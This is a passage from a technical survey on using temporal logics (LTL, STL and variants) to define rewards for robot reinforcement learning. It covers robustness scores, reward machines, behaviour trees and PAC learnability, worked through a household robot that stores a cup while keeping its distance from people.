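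Ground-Compose-Reinforce did not run on hardware either, and the labels for its recordings came from a hand-written function with access to the simulator. Li, Klassen and colleagues suggest that people could label the recordings instead. The predicted labels would still sometimes be wrong, and an automaton cannot recover from some of these errors. For example, after a single false detection of `near`, it stays in "failed" for the rest of the run.

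## Graded satisfaction: signal temporal logic as a reward

An automaton can reward the robot for finishing a stage of its task, but it provides no feedback between stages. A single yes-or-no verdict at the end of the run provides even less. Suppose an untrained robot gets the cup into the drawer once in 10,000 runs. At five minutes per run, its first success would take about 35 days of practice on average. Every earlier failure would score 0, whether the robot left the cup two centimetres from the drawer or never touched it. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, can distinguish these failures because an STL formula can yield a number as well as a verdict.

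### Formulas over measurements

STL uses threshold predicates where LTL uses atomic propositions. A threshold predicate has the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ(x) is a number computed from the state x. For the cup task, let c be the distance in metres from the cup to the centre of the middle drawer, and d the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person. If the cup counts as stored within 10 cm of the centre, the predicate for storing it is 0.10 − c ≥ 0. The predicate for keeping the robot at least 0.5 m from people is d − 0.5 ≥ 0.

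The temporal operators carry time limits. `F[a,b] φ` means that φ holds at some time between a and b from now, and `G[a,b] φ` that it holds throughout that interval. `φ U[a,b] ψ` means that ψ comes true within the interval and φ holds until then. With times in seconds, the whole instruction becomes

`F[0,300] (0.10 − c ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,300] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0)`

The robustness of a run, written ρ, says by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

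- μ(x) ≥ 0 scores μ(x) at the present time.
- ¬φ scores minus the score of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- `G[a,b] φ` scores the minimum of φ's scores over the interval, and `F[a,b] φ` the maximum.
- For `φ U[a,b] ψ`, the program takes each time t′ in the interval and finds the smaller of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score up to t′. The largest of these values is the score.

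A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it doesn't.

Here are two runs, with one sample per minute to keep the arithmetic short:

| Time (s) | 0 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 0.10 − c | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Run A: d − 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Run B: 0.10 − c | −1.10 | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
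| Run B: d − 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In run A, "eventually" takes the maximum of the first row, 0.06, and "always" takes the minimum of the second, 0.30. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so ρ = 0.06 and the run satisfies the formula. In run B, the cup clause also scores 0.06, but the robot came within 35 cm of someone after two minutes, so the distance clause and the whole run both score −0.15.

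Run B delivered the cup a minute earlier than run A, but this does not affect either score. Tumova and colleagues call this measure space robustness and distinguish it from temporal robustness, which measures how much delay or advance a run could tolerate.

### The toast-placing robot

An early test of such scores as rewards came from Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. They used truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which has the same min and max rules but does not require time limits. A designer who has to put a limit on every step of placing a beer in a fridge, they argued, may choose one that the robot cannot meet. (Many versions of STL now let the designer leave the limits out.)

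In the physical experiment, a Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional reward that combined the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and the gripper's opening, with three weights tuned by hand. This reward favored a closed gripper until it came within 3 cm of the slot, and an open one after that. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each lasting about six seconds, for a total of about 80 minutes of movement. The policy trained on the formula then succeeded in all ten trials. The policy trained on the conventional reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

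Li, Vasile and Belta could not search systematically for better weights on a physical robot, so a better conventional reward may exist. In simulation, where they could search, a well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the formula-based reward when an arm had to reach one goal around two obstacles. The formula-based reward did clearly better when the arm had to visit three goals in order. They judged the simulated policies by TLTL robustness, which favours the policy trained on it, but the toast result does not depend on that choice.

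The toast formula also refers only to the gripper, whose position cameras tracked. A robot that dropped the bread on the way and opened an empty gripper at the slot would therefore have earned the same score as one that delivered it.

Scores like these are best generated by software. Li, Vasile and Belta print an expanded score in which the clause about the table and the toaster has a max where it should have a min to express "neither". As printed, an arm inside the toaster would satisfy the clause as long as it was not also inside the table. The max is probably a misprint, since their program generated the reward from the formula.

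### What the minimum hides

Run A scored 0.06 because the cup ended up 4 cm from the centre of the drawer. The score would have been the same whether the robot passed people at 60 cm or at three metres. The robot can raise the score only by centring the cup more precisely than anyone asked.

In *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, Ahmad (2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay at least one metre from an obstacle. A run that stays at 1.01 metres throughout scores 0.01, and so does a run that stays at five metres except for a single moment at 1.01.

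The minimum is a bigger problem after a violation. Once run B has scored −0.15 for coming too close, nothing later in the run can raise the total above −0.15. The cup clause reaches −0.15 when the cup is 25 cm from the centre of the drawer, so carrying it the rest of the way does not raise the total.

The clauses may also use different units. Suppose the designer also requires the robot never to grip the cup with more than 20 newtons, written 20 − f ≥ 0. An untrained arm squeezes with 25 newtons while it is 30 cm from a person. The force clause scores −5 and the distance clause −0.2, so the run scores −5. Backing away from the person does not raise the score until the grip falls below 20.2 newtons.

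*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), which uses STL to grade finished runs by six policies, may contain a real case. One rule sets a minimum height of 0.25 for the end of the arm while it is in contact with something. The scores cluster around 0 and 80. A height of 80 seems impossible on that scale, so the upper cluster presumably reflects the contact reading.

The learning signal becomes sparser as runs get longer. With one sample per second, the cup formula uses 602 measurements, and a small change to nearly any one of them does not change the score. The learner also receives the score only at the end, and must work out which of 300 actions deserve the credit. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) measured the effect of length on a simulated moving point. Three reinforcement learning methods that did well over 50 or 100 steps got much worse as the horizon grew towards 1,000.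 Two methods that optimise whole trajectories against the robustness score continued to do well, so the difficulty comes partly from how reinforcement learning assigns credit, not only from the score.

Robustness depends on the whole run, so the learner again needs some memory in its state. For the cup formula, two extra numbers are enough: the best cup score and the worst distance score so far. A rule such as "close any drawer within 30 seconds of opening it" needs more, because the state has to record when each drawer opened. One general solution is to store the recent history in the state. For a state of 57 numbers, like the one in Safety-Gymnasium's drawer task, 300 steps of history take 17,100 numbers.

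### Smoothing and rescaling

The usual way to make hidden clauses count is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, such as

softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₙ))

With k = 10, run A's clause scores of 0.06 and 0.30 give a smooth minimum of 0.051. If the robot keeps another 30 cm away from people, the smooth minimum rises to 0.060, while the true minimum stays at 0.06.

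The approximation can get the verdict wrong. Suppose the robot stays 80 cm from the nearest person for the whole run, so that all 301 samples score 0.30. The softmin is then 0.30 − log(301)/10 = −0.27, and a run that obeyed the rule counts as a violation. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the flat regions. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) calls a measure sound if its sign always matches the verdict, and compares measures on soundness and smoothness. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) compares measures by how well they help a learner, and proposes a class designed to speed up learning.

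Ahmad works with a measure that stays sound, the arithmetic-geometric mean robustness that Mehdipour and colleagues introduced in 2019. The designer first scales every predicate to lie between −1 and 1. If all n scores under an "and" or an "always" are positive, the result is

((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + rₙ))^(1/n) − 1

Unless every score is positive, the new measure is the sum of the negative scores divided by n, the number of scores, so reducing any violation helps. When all scores are positive, three moments at 0.01 give 0.01, while two at 0.80 and one at 0.01 give 0.48. The ordinary minimum is 0.01 in both cases. In Ahmad's planning experiment with a wheeled robot, the planner found a route that satisfied the specification when it used the new measure, but not when it used the minimum.

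But three moments at 0.30 score only 0.30. The measure therefore ranks a robot that nearly touches the limit once above one that keeps a steady, moderate distance. This may be fine near a vase on a shelf, but near people the owner arguably wants the minimum, which depends only on the worst moment.

Scaling causes a similar problem. Dividing the force score by 20 and the distance score by 0.5 turns −5 and −0.2 into −0.25 and −0.4, so the robot now attends to the person first. Multiplying a predicate by a positive constant never changes whether it is satisfied, but it does change which fault training corrects first and which of two satisfying runs scores higher. Li, Vasile and Belta had to rescale their gripper readings, which ran from 0 to 100, by hand. Weighted STL, which Tumova and colleagues mention, lets the designer specify how much each part of a formula matters. Either way, someone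 still has to choose relative weights, which was one of the problems with hand-written rewards.

### Fixing the times in advance

Meng and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the operator "eventually", which leaves the timing open. If the robot has to visit A and B at some point within 160 steps, the formula doesn't specify the order or the times. Their method, TGPO, picks concrete times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and gives them to the policy as part of its input. The task then becomes a sequence of timed goals, and the reward can depend on the distance to the next one. To find good times, TGPO mixes random proposals, the best earlier ones, and proposals that a second network, the critic, predicts will earn a high reward.

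They tested it in five simulated environments, with ten STL tasks in each:

- a point moving in a plane
- a wheeled robot
- a seven-joint Franka Panda arm
- a quadrotor drone
- a four-legged "ant"

TGPO's success rate was on average 31.6% better than the best competing method's. For the moving point the gain was small, 87.5% against 84.1%. On the quadrotor and the ant, TGPO reached 86.5% and 61.6%, while most of the other methods stayed below 10%. The comparison favored the other methods, because they had ten attempts at each starting position and kept the one with the highest robustness, while TGPO had one attempt.

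Meng and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in the moving-point environment:

| Reward during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness at the end of the run only | 11.7% |
| Plus a penalty for entering forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| Plus that penalty and a bonus for each subgoal | 49.8% |
| Plus that penalty and the distance to the next subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

So robustness alone was a poor reward even for a point in a plane, and most of the improvement came from ordinary penalties and distances. The formula determined which distances to use and was used to evaluate the result. But the full reward has four weights, and the penalty for forbidden regions ranged from 1.5 for the ant to 3.5 for the wheeled robot. TGPO cannot yet handle "or" or "always eventually", and the tests used at most five adjustable times.

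*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) fixes the region as well as the time. An existing method first computes a tube, a region of the state space that moves and changes size over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre m(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is proportional to r(t) − ‖x − m(t)‖. Computing it requires the current time but no history. A TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, learned a 35-second course in about an hour, though the paper doesn't make clear whether the test used a physical robot. The method also learned to control a simulated cart-pole, a cart with a pole hinged on top, although the cart briefly left its tube. In a kitchen, the greater difficulty is that a tube computed before the run can't account for where people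 will walk.

### Reward machines driven by STL

Reward machines are another way to handle the history problem. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas over short stretches of time as the events that move a reward machine from state to state. It avoids using long formulas for step-by-step reward, because the robustness of a long formula gives little information before the run is over.

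One of their simulated tasks was to balance the pole while driving the cart to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and staying there. The machine paid 1 point per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 in B. Some policies went to A and stopped, collecting 2 points a step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added the formula

`F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)`

which detects a cart that remains on the left for 300 steps, and ended the run when it came true. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points, where some had previously stalled at around 800. The formula was a neat way to describe the unwanted behaviour, but somebody had to notice that behaviour first.

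Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build a reward machine by translating the formula into an automaton with a clock. Whenever a new deadline starts to run, the program adds an entry to a list, containing the elapsed time and the automaton's state. The reward depends only on this list, which replaces the full history.

They tested the method on five simulated systems, including three robot arms and a dexterous hand. Each had to move to one side, then to the other, without going too far. A harder version also required a return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The competing methods used robustness as their reward and had either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a network with memory. Without the return deadline, the new method satisfied the formula in every test run on most systems, and the others were competitive on only one arm.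 With the deadline, the others did substantially worse, while the new method stayed at or near 100%. The new method's list is limited, to 50 entries in these tests, and a formula with many deadlines running at once could fill it.

### Temporal behavior trees

Many robot programmers already organise tasks as behavior trees, whose branches run in sequence, in parallel, or as fallbacks for one another. Schirmer and colleagues introduced temporal behavior trees, which have an STL formula at each leaf, in 2024 to monitor recorded runs. The cup task would be a parallel node with two children. One is a sequence, "grasp the cup" and then "reach the drawer". The other is a leaf with the formula "always stay half a metre away".

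Several groups have turned these trees into rewards. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) uses them to shape rewards from flawed demonstrations. *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) puts LTL formulas at the leaves and finds that the rewards let a learner succeed where plain reinforcement learning failed. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) keeps STL and rewards each step by the change in the robustness of the run so far. It adds two terms to correct the defects of the minimum. One penalises every further moment of a safety violation, so the robot still has a reason to back away once a violation has begun. The other rewards progress in every child of a parallel node, not just the weakest. The method, TBTCL,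 also trains on the leaves before the whole tree.

They compared TBTCL with plain STL robustness on a letter grid and on a simulated point that steers around hazards, using 20 training runs for each result. Both methods learned to visit two places in order in every run. When the task was to reach a goal and avoid hazards, TBTCL satisfied the formula in 85% of runs on the grid, compared with 74% for plain robustness. With the moving point, the rates were 64% and 0%. The cup task also requires reaching a goal while avoiding something, so plain robustness's failure with the moving point matters more than its success on sequences. However, both domains are tiny, and neither involves a robot's body.

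### How much margin the owner wants

The owner asked only for half a metre, but a robot that maximises the distance may wait until everyone has left the kitchen. Some margin is still useful because the measurements are inexact. Taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges an error, so if every distance is wrong by at most 5 cm, the robustness is also wrong by at most 5 cm. A measured score above 0.05 therefore guarantees that the true distances satisfied the formula at the sampled moments. Run A scored 0.06, so it just passes. Margin beyond 0.05 gives no further protection against this error.

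Maximising the average margin can make violations more common. Suppose a low-risk policy scores 0.02 in every run. A riskier one scores 0.10 in four runs out of five and −0.15 in the fifth, when the agent comes within 35 cm of someone. The riskier policy has the higher average, 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that their reward can favour such a policy when outcomes are uncertain. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid maximising expected robustness for the same reason.

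One remedy is to cap the score at the margin the owner needs. With a cap of 0.05, the bold policy averages 0.01 and the careful one 0.02. If some policy reaches the cap in every run, no policy with violations can match its average. Bozkurt and colleagues do something similar by treating each measurement as slightly noisy, so that being further inside a boundary raises the probability that a predicate holds, but only up to a point. When they removed this feature, the policies satisfied the formula about as often, though usually with smaller margins, so the feature was not necessary for learning the task in their experiments.

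An uncapped margin is still useful for reviewing finished runs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* uses it to show which runs broke a rule and by how much. A yes-or-no verdict would treat a robot that stayed 51 cm from a child and one that stayed two metres away as equally successful, but an engineer would want to know how close the first one came.

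## What an agent can be guaranteed to learn from a formula

An automaton turns a formula into rewards that a standard algorithm can maximise. For discounted rewards in a finite MDP, some algorithms guarantee that the learned policy is probably close to the best one after a number of samples that the designer can calculate beforehand. This guarantee also holds for formulas with a deadline, but not for "eventually" or "always" without one.

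### A stuck drawer

Suppose the middle drawer sticks, and the robot can try to open it in two ways. Yanking the handle opens the drawer half the time; otherwise the handle comes off and the drawer stays shut permanently. Gently working the drawer loose opens it with a small probability ε each second and can't break anything. The task is `F open`, with no time limit. The gentle method satisfies it with probability 1, and yanking satisfies it with probability 0.5.

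Apart from the drawer itself, this is a four-state example from Jothimurugan and colleagues. They give a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal state, so a run that gets there at step k collects γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ/(1 − γ). The yank takes one step, and its expected total is

½ · γ/(1 − γ)

The gentle method takes one step to get into position, then opens the drawer at step k with probability ε(1 − ε)^(k−2). Summing over k = 2, 3, 4, … gives an expected total of

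εγ² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)]

The yank has the higher total when ½ > εγ/(1 − γ + γε), which simplifies to ε < (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0101. If ε is 0.005, the yank has a total of 49.5 and the gentle method 32.8, so the optimal policy under this reward breaks the handle in half of its runs. Giving a single reward on arrival instead multiplies both totals by 1 − γ and leaves their order unchanged.

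A larger γ lowers the threshold, but for every γ below 1 some ε still falls under it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that changing the reward does not help either. The designer has to fix the reward without knowing the probabilities. Suppose that yanking always works and the gentle method never does. A suitable reward must then give yanking the higher total, by some margin. If the probabilities change slightly, so that yanking very occasionally fails and the gentle method has a minute chance of working each second, the gentle method is better, because it eventually succeeds with certainty. But under that method the drawer will almost certainly stay stuck until discounting has made any further reward negligible, so the totals hardly change and yanking still has the higher one.

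The argument also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so a reward machine has the same problem. A similar proof applies to the operator "always".

Alur, Bansal and colleagues show that averaging can replace discounting for these two operators. If a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the drawer has opened, the long-run average is 1 for runs in which the drawer opens and 0 for all others. But no single machine works in every MDP for the patrol formula `G F kitchen`, because a robot that keeps returning to the kitchen forever, but very rarely, satisfies the formula with a low average.

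### Two kitchens that look the same

For a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the designer chooses a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. An algorithm has the guarantee if, after N samples, the value of its policy is within η of the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on η, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

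Discounted rewards allow such a guarantee because they limit how much rare events can matter. With γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 460 steps contribute at most 1% of the largest possible total. An event too rare to show up in training will usually not occur within those 460 steps.

Without discounting, a tiny probability can determine whether a policy succeeds or fails. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* with a pair of mirror-image MDPs, which the drawer can illustrate. In kitchen A, each upward pull opens the drawer with probability p, and each downward pull breaks it with probability p. In kitchen B, the effects are swapped. In both kitchens, a pull that neither opens nor breaks the drawer has no effect.

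If p is one in a million, the two kitchens' transition probabilities differ by at most one in a million. Yet a robot that always pulls upwards succeeds with probability 1 in kitchen A and 0 in kitchen B. Formulas like `F open` are therefore not robust, meaning that a tiny change in the surroundings can turn the best policy into the worst. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) had already made this point about "always". For example, if a robot never comes too close to anyone in one corridor but does so on one trip in a million in another, then over an unlimited number of trips the first corridor satisfies `G ¬near` with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

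The impossibility of a PAC guarantee follows quickly. Whichever way the robot pulls, nothing happens in N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner's data are then the same in both kitchens, so it has no basis for choosing a direction. It can't hedge either, because any policy's success probabilities in the two kitchens add up to 1. In at least one kitchen, then, the learner goes wrong at least half the time when it has seen nothing happen. Its failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping this below δ requires

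N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For 90% confidence, the robot would need about 1,600 attempts if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. At ten seconds per attempt, that would take four and a half hours in the first case and about six months in the second. Since p can be any positive number, no N is large enough for every kitchen. The formula `G ¬broken` fails in the same two kitchens. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for "eventually" and "always".

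Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran several existing algorithms on such MDPs, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A team training a robot doesn't know p, so it can't tell how close it is to having enough samples.

### What a deadline changes

An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

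For the "only if" half, they show that with every other formula, some loop of events can repeat any number of times and the verdict can still flip. For example, a robot satisfies `G ¬near` if it keeps its distance forever, but one step too close violates the formula, no matter how long the robot has kept its distance. They then build a pair of mirror-image MDPs around the loop, like the two kitchens.

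For the "if" half, the program gives a reward only at step H, which is 1 if the run satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. For the cup instruction, H is 300. Discounting doesn't cause a problem because every successful run receives the same total reward, whether the cup arrived after one minute or four. Algorithms with PAC guarantees for a fixed number of steps can then learn the task, provided the state includes a clock and the automaton's state.

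This reward also gives the right choice for the stuck drawer. With ε = 0.005, the gentle method opens the drawer within five minutes 78% of the time, so it is the better choice. Under a discounted reward on arrival, yanking would still score higher, at 0.495 to about 0.33. If the owner allows only two minutes, the gentle method's chance drops to 45% and yanking becomes the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the owner's deadline rather than on a discount factor chosen to make training work.

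### Assuming something about the surroundings

If a task has no deadline, a guarantee can rely instead on knowledge about the MDP, such as a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. For example, if every possible outcome in the kitchen has a probability of at least 0.001, a designer can rule out an outcome with 99% confidence after about 4,600 attempts without it. Ashok and colleagues (2019) gave a PAC algorithm that uses such a bound. The bound is hard to justify for a physical robot because it excludes rare events that nobody has seen yet. Without enough data, the same group's method can still return a policy and the smallest tolerance it can support, but that tolerance may be 1, which gives no guarantee.

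Other methods assume a bound on time. Fu and Topcu's method (2014) requires knowing how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state. The method of Perez and colleagues (2024) uses a similar quantity, a mixing time T, and needs about |S|³|A|T³/η⁴ samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and η is the tolerance. For a toy problem with 100 states, four actions, a mixing time of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 4 × 10¹⁶ samples, which would take more than a billion years at one per second. The learner may find a good policy far sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

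Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, come much closer to the minimum for tasks that never end. Their example is a robot that should keep servicing several places and must also keep returning to its charger with at least a given probability. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs 1/p + B/η² samples for each state-action pair. B is a bound on the expected time before the robot settles into its long-run behaviour, and p is a lower bound on the probabilities of moves within regions where it can stay forever. With p = 0.001, B = 200 steps and η = 0.05, the two terms are 1,000 and 80,000.

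They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term. A robot may have to find out whether a room has any way back to the places it should revisit, and if the way back opens with probability p, this takes about 1/p attempts. Their algorithm assumes it can sample from any state on request. A simulator allows this, but with a physical robot somebody would have to set up each state by hand.

### Changing the logic or the discounting

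*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives a PAC guarantee without such assumptions by changing what the operators mean. With a discount factor λ, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first comes true at step n. "Always p" scores 1 − λᵐ if p first fails at step m, and 1 if it never fails. A formula joined by "and" gets the smaller of its parts' scores.

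The guarantee applies to the new formula, which describes a different task from the original. Let λ be 0.99, and suppose the robot comes too close to someone after 100 seconds and delivers the cup after 110. The safety clause scores 0.63 and the delivery clause 0.33, so the run scores 0.33, the lower of the two. A detour that keeps clear of everyone but takes 140 seconds scores 0.24. Discounted LTL therefore ranks the violation above the detour, as the small penalty for coming near people does. Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out this kind of trade-off. If the two clauses conflict, the best policy stays safe for the first log 0.5/log λ steps (69 in this case) and then heads for the goal as fast as it can.

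If every operator has the same discount factor λ, a reward machine can express the discounted formula exactly. When the factors differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Alur, Bastani and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can compute an optimal policy in that case, even when the MDP is known.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues had earlier suggested random deadlines. In their geometric LTL, each operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. If that chance is 1/300 per second, "always" lasts five minutes on average. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance each second of coming too close to someone, it then violates `G ¬near` in about 0.03% of runs instead of all of them. Small errors in the estimated probabilities then have small effects, which makes learning possible.

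*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) presents a method that keeps the formula's ordinary meaning. The method gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state of the formula's Büchi automaton and applies the discount factor only at those steps, so waiting does not reduce the return. For the stuck drawer with γ = 0.99, the gentle method is worth 100 and the yank 50, however small ε is. This is consistent with the theorem of Alur, Bansal and colleagues, which concerns discount factors below 1, because here the factor is exactly 1 until the drawer opens.

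Eventual discounting also corrects a fault in how ordinary discounting ranks patrol policies. Suppose one policy always reaches an accepting state on every second step. Another reaches one on every step in 60% of runs but gets the robot permanently stuck in the other 40%. Ordinary discounting gives the reliable policy a value of about 50 and the risky one 60, while eventual discounting gives them 100 and 60.

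Voloshin and colleagues prove that the best policy under their reward satisfies the formula with a probability within 2 log(1/γ) × O of the highest possible. Here O is the largest expected number of accepting visits in runs that go on to fail, under any policy. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.2 if O is 10, but about 2 if O is 100, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A designer who does not know the MDP does not know O. The bound also does not limit how many samples it takes to find the best policy under the reward.

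A designer can also keep ordinary rewards and fit the discount factors to the MDP. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derive rewards and discount factors from the formula so that maximising the total also maximises the probability of satisfaction. But the right factor depends on the transition probabilities, as Jothimurugan and colleagues note. For the stuck drawer, γ has to exceed 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.995 if ε is 0.005 and 0.999999 if ε is one in a million. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, says that methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because such settings are difficult to choose and because the methods need too many samples.

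### Guarantees in the limit

A weaker guarantee is that the learner's policies eventually become optimal, with no bound on how long this takes. Two papers from 2026 give this guarantee for reachability tasks, which have the form `F goal`. Their results also matter for other formulas, because the product with an automaton reduces any LTL task to reaching certain sets of states.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) starts from the PAC algorithms that need a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Its algorithm guesses the bound and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k it assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it also uses 1/2ᵏ as its target for both the tolerance and the failure probability. Eventually the guess is correct and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best,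 so any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. Since the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

The algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 1, to reach a stage after which every policy it produces is optimal, but the learner can't tell when it has reached that stage. If the stuck drawer has ε = 0.005, the guess is correct from stage 8 onwards, but only someone who already knows ε can work this out. The general theory gives little help, because even for an MDP with four states, two actions and probabilities in steps of 0.001, the proven lower bound on the gap between policies is about 10⁻⁵⁵, which corresponds to stage 184.

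In practice the algorithm did much better. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies had typically stopped improving by stage 2. On one of them, dining philosophers, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before there was evidence that the policy was optimal, because the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove a similar guarantee for a much simpler algorithm, Quasar, which is ordinary Q-learning without the discount factor. The program stores an estimated success probability for each state and action, fixes the value at 1 for the goal and 0 for dead ends, and after each step moves the estimate towards the best estimate at the next state. Discounting normally ensures that errors shrink with each round of updates. They prove that, without discounting, suitably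 weighted errors still shrink by a factor of 1 − 1/T, where T is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy. With probability 1, the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate is optimal from some point on.

The proof requires that the agent can't put off the end of a run forever, but a household robot can usually do so by standing still. The standard remedy is to merge each region where the agent could linger into a single state, which requires knowing which moves are possible there. The two kitchens with the mirror-image drawers meet the proof's requirement because every pull has some chance of ending the run. Quasar will therefore eventually find the right direction in both, but the PAC impossibility still applies, so no fixed number of samples can guarantee that it has.

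Some of Quasar's success on its benchmarks comes from how error was measured. A variant that replays each run backwards reached an error below 0.01 on all nine benchmarks, and needed only five samples on the smallest. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues reached that error on only two, and needed 28 million samples on the smallest. But the error is in the estimated success probability, not the quality of the policy. On six benchmarks the true probability is 1, and one successful run is enough to set the variant's estimate to 1. On another it is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already within 0.01. The other two benchmarks are more informative, and the variant needed about 10,000 samples on one and 10 million on the other. At one sample per second, a robot would take almost four months to collect 10 million samples, for an MDP with about a thousand states.

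### How much this matters for physical tasks

The impossibility results do not apply to the cup instruction, because its five-minute limit makes it finitary. The same is true of most errands, which are limited by the robot's battery and by how long the owner will wait. But patrols and maintenance tasks, such as keeping the fridge closed, have no natural end. The owner also presumably wants the robot to keep its distance from people for as long as it is in the house, not only while it is carrying a cup.

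A designer can give such tasks an artificial end, for example by requiring the robot to keep its distance for 30 days. This restores the PAC guarantee in theory, but gathering the evidence can take far longer. Even to check a finished policy, a team needs 299 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the policy violates the rule in fewer than 1% of runs. One robot can finish these in about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes, but needs more than 24 years if each lasts 30 days. A fleet of 299 robots would need a month for the 30-day runs.

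PAC learning is infeasible on physical robots, even for five-minute tasks. The number of samples it requires grows with the number of states, and a coarse model of the kitchen with 1,000 positions for the robot, 1,000 for a person and ten for the cup has ten million states. With ten actions, trying each action once in each state would take more than three years at one sample per second. Dong and colleagues trained their robot arms within minutes, but without a PAC guarantee.

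If the trials of those arms were independent and typical of later use, 30 successes out of 30 still show with 95% confidence that an arm's success rate is above 90%. This result does not depend on how the arm learned, and it does not show whether a better policy exists. Alur, Bansal and colleagues list this kind of independent checking as an advantage of a logical specification. For a household robot with a deadline, it is probably more useful than a guarantee about the learning algorithm, because the owner needs to know how often the cup will end up in the drawer, not how close the policy is to the best possible one.

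## Connecting a formula's propositions to physical events

The formula `F stored ∧ G ¬near` does not specify how a robot determines whether `stored` or `near` is true at a given moment. The labelling function must do that, so writing the task in logic does not solve the measurement problem. Testing a finished policy also depends on the labels. If the detector for `near` misses half of all violations, 299 runs without a detected violation show with 95% confidence only that the policy breaks the rule in fewer than 2% of runs, whereas the bound would be 1% if the detector caught every violation.

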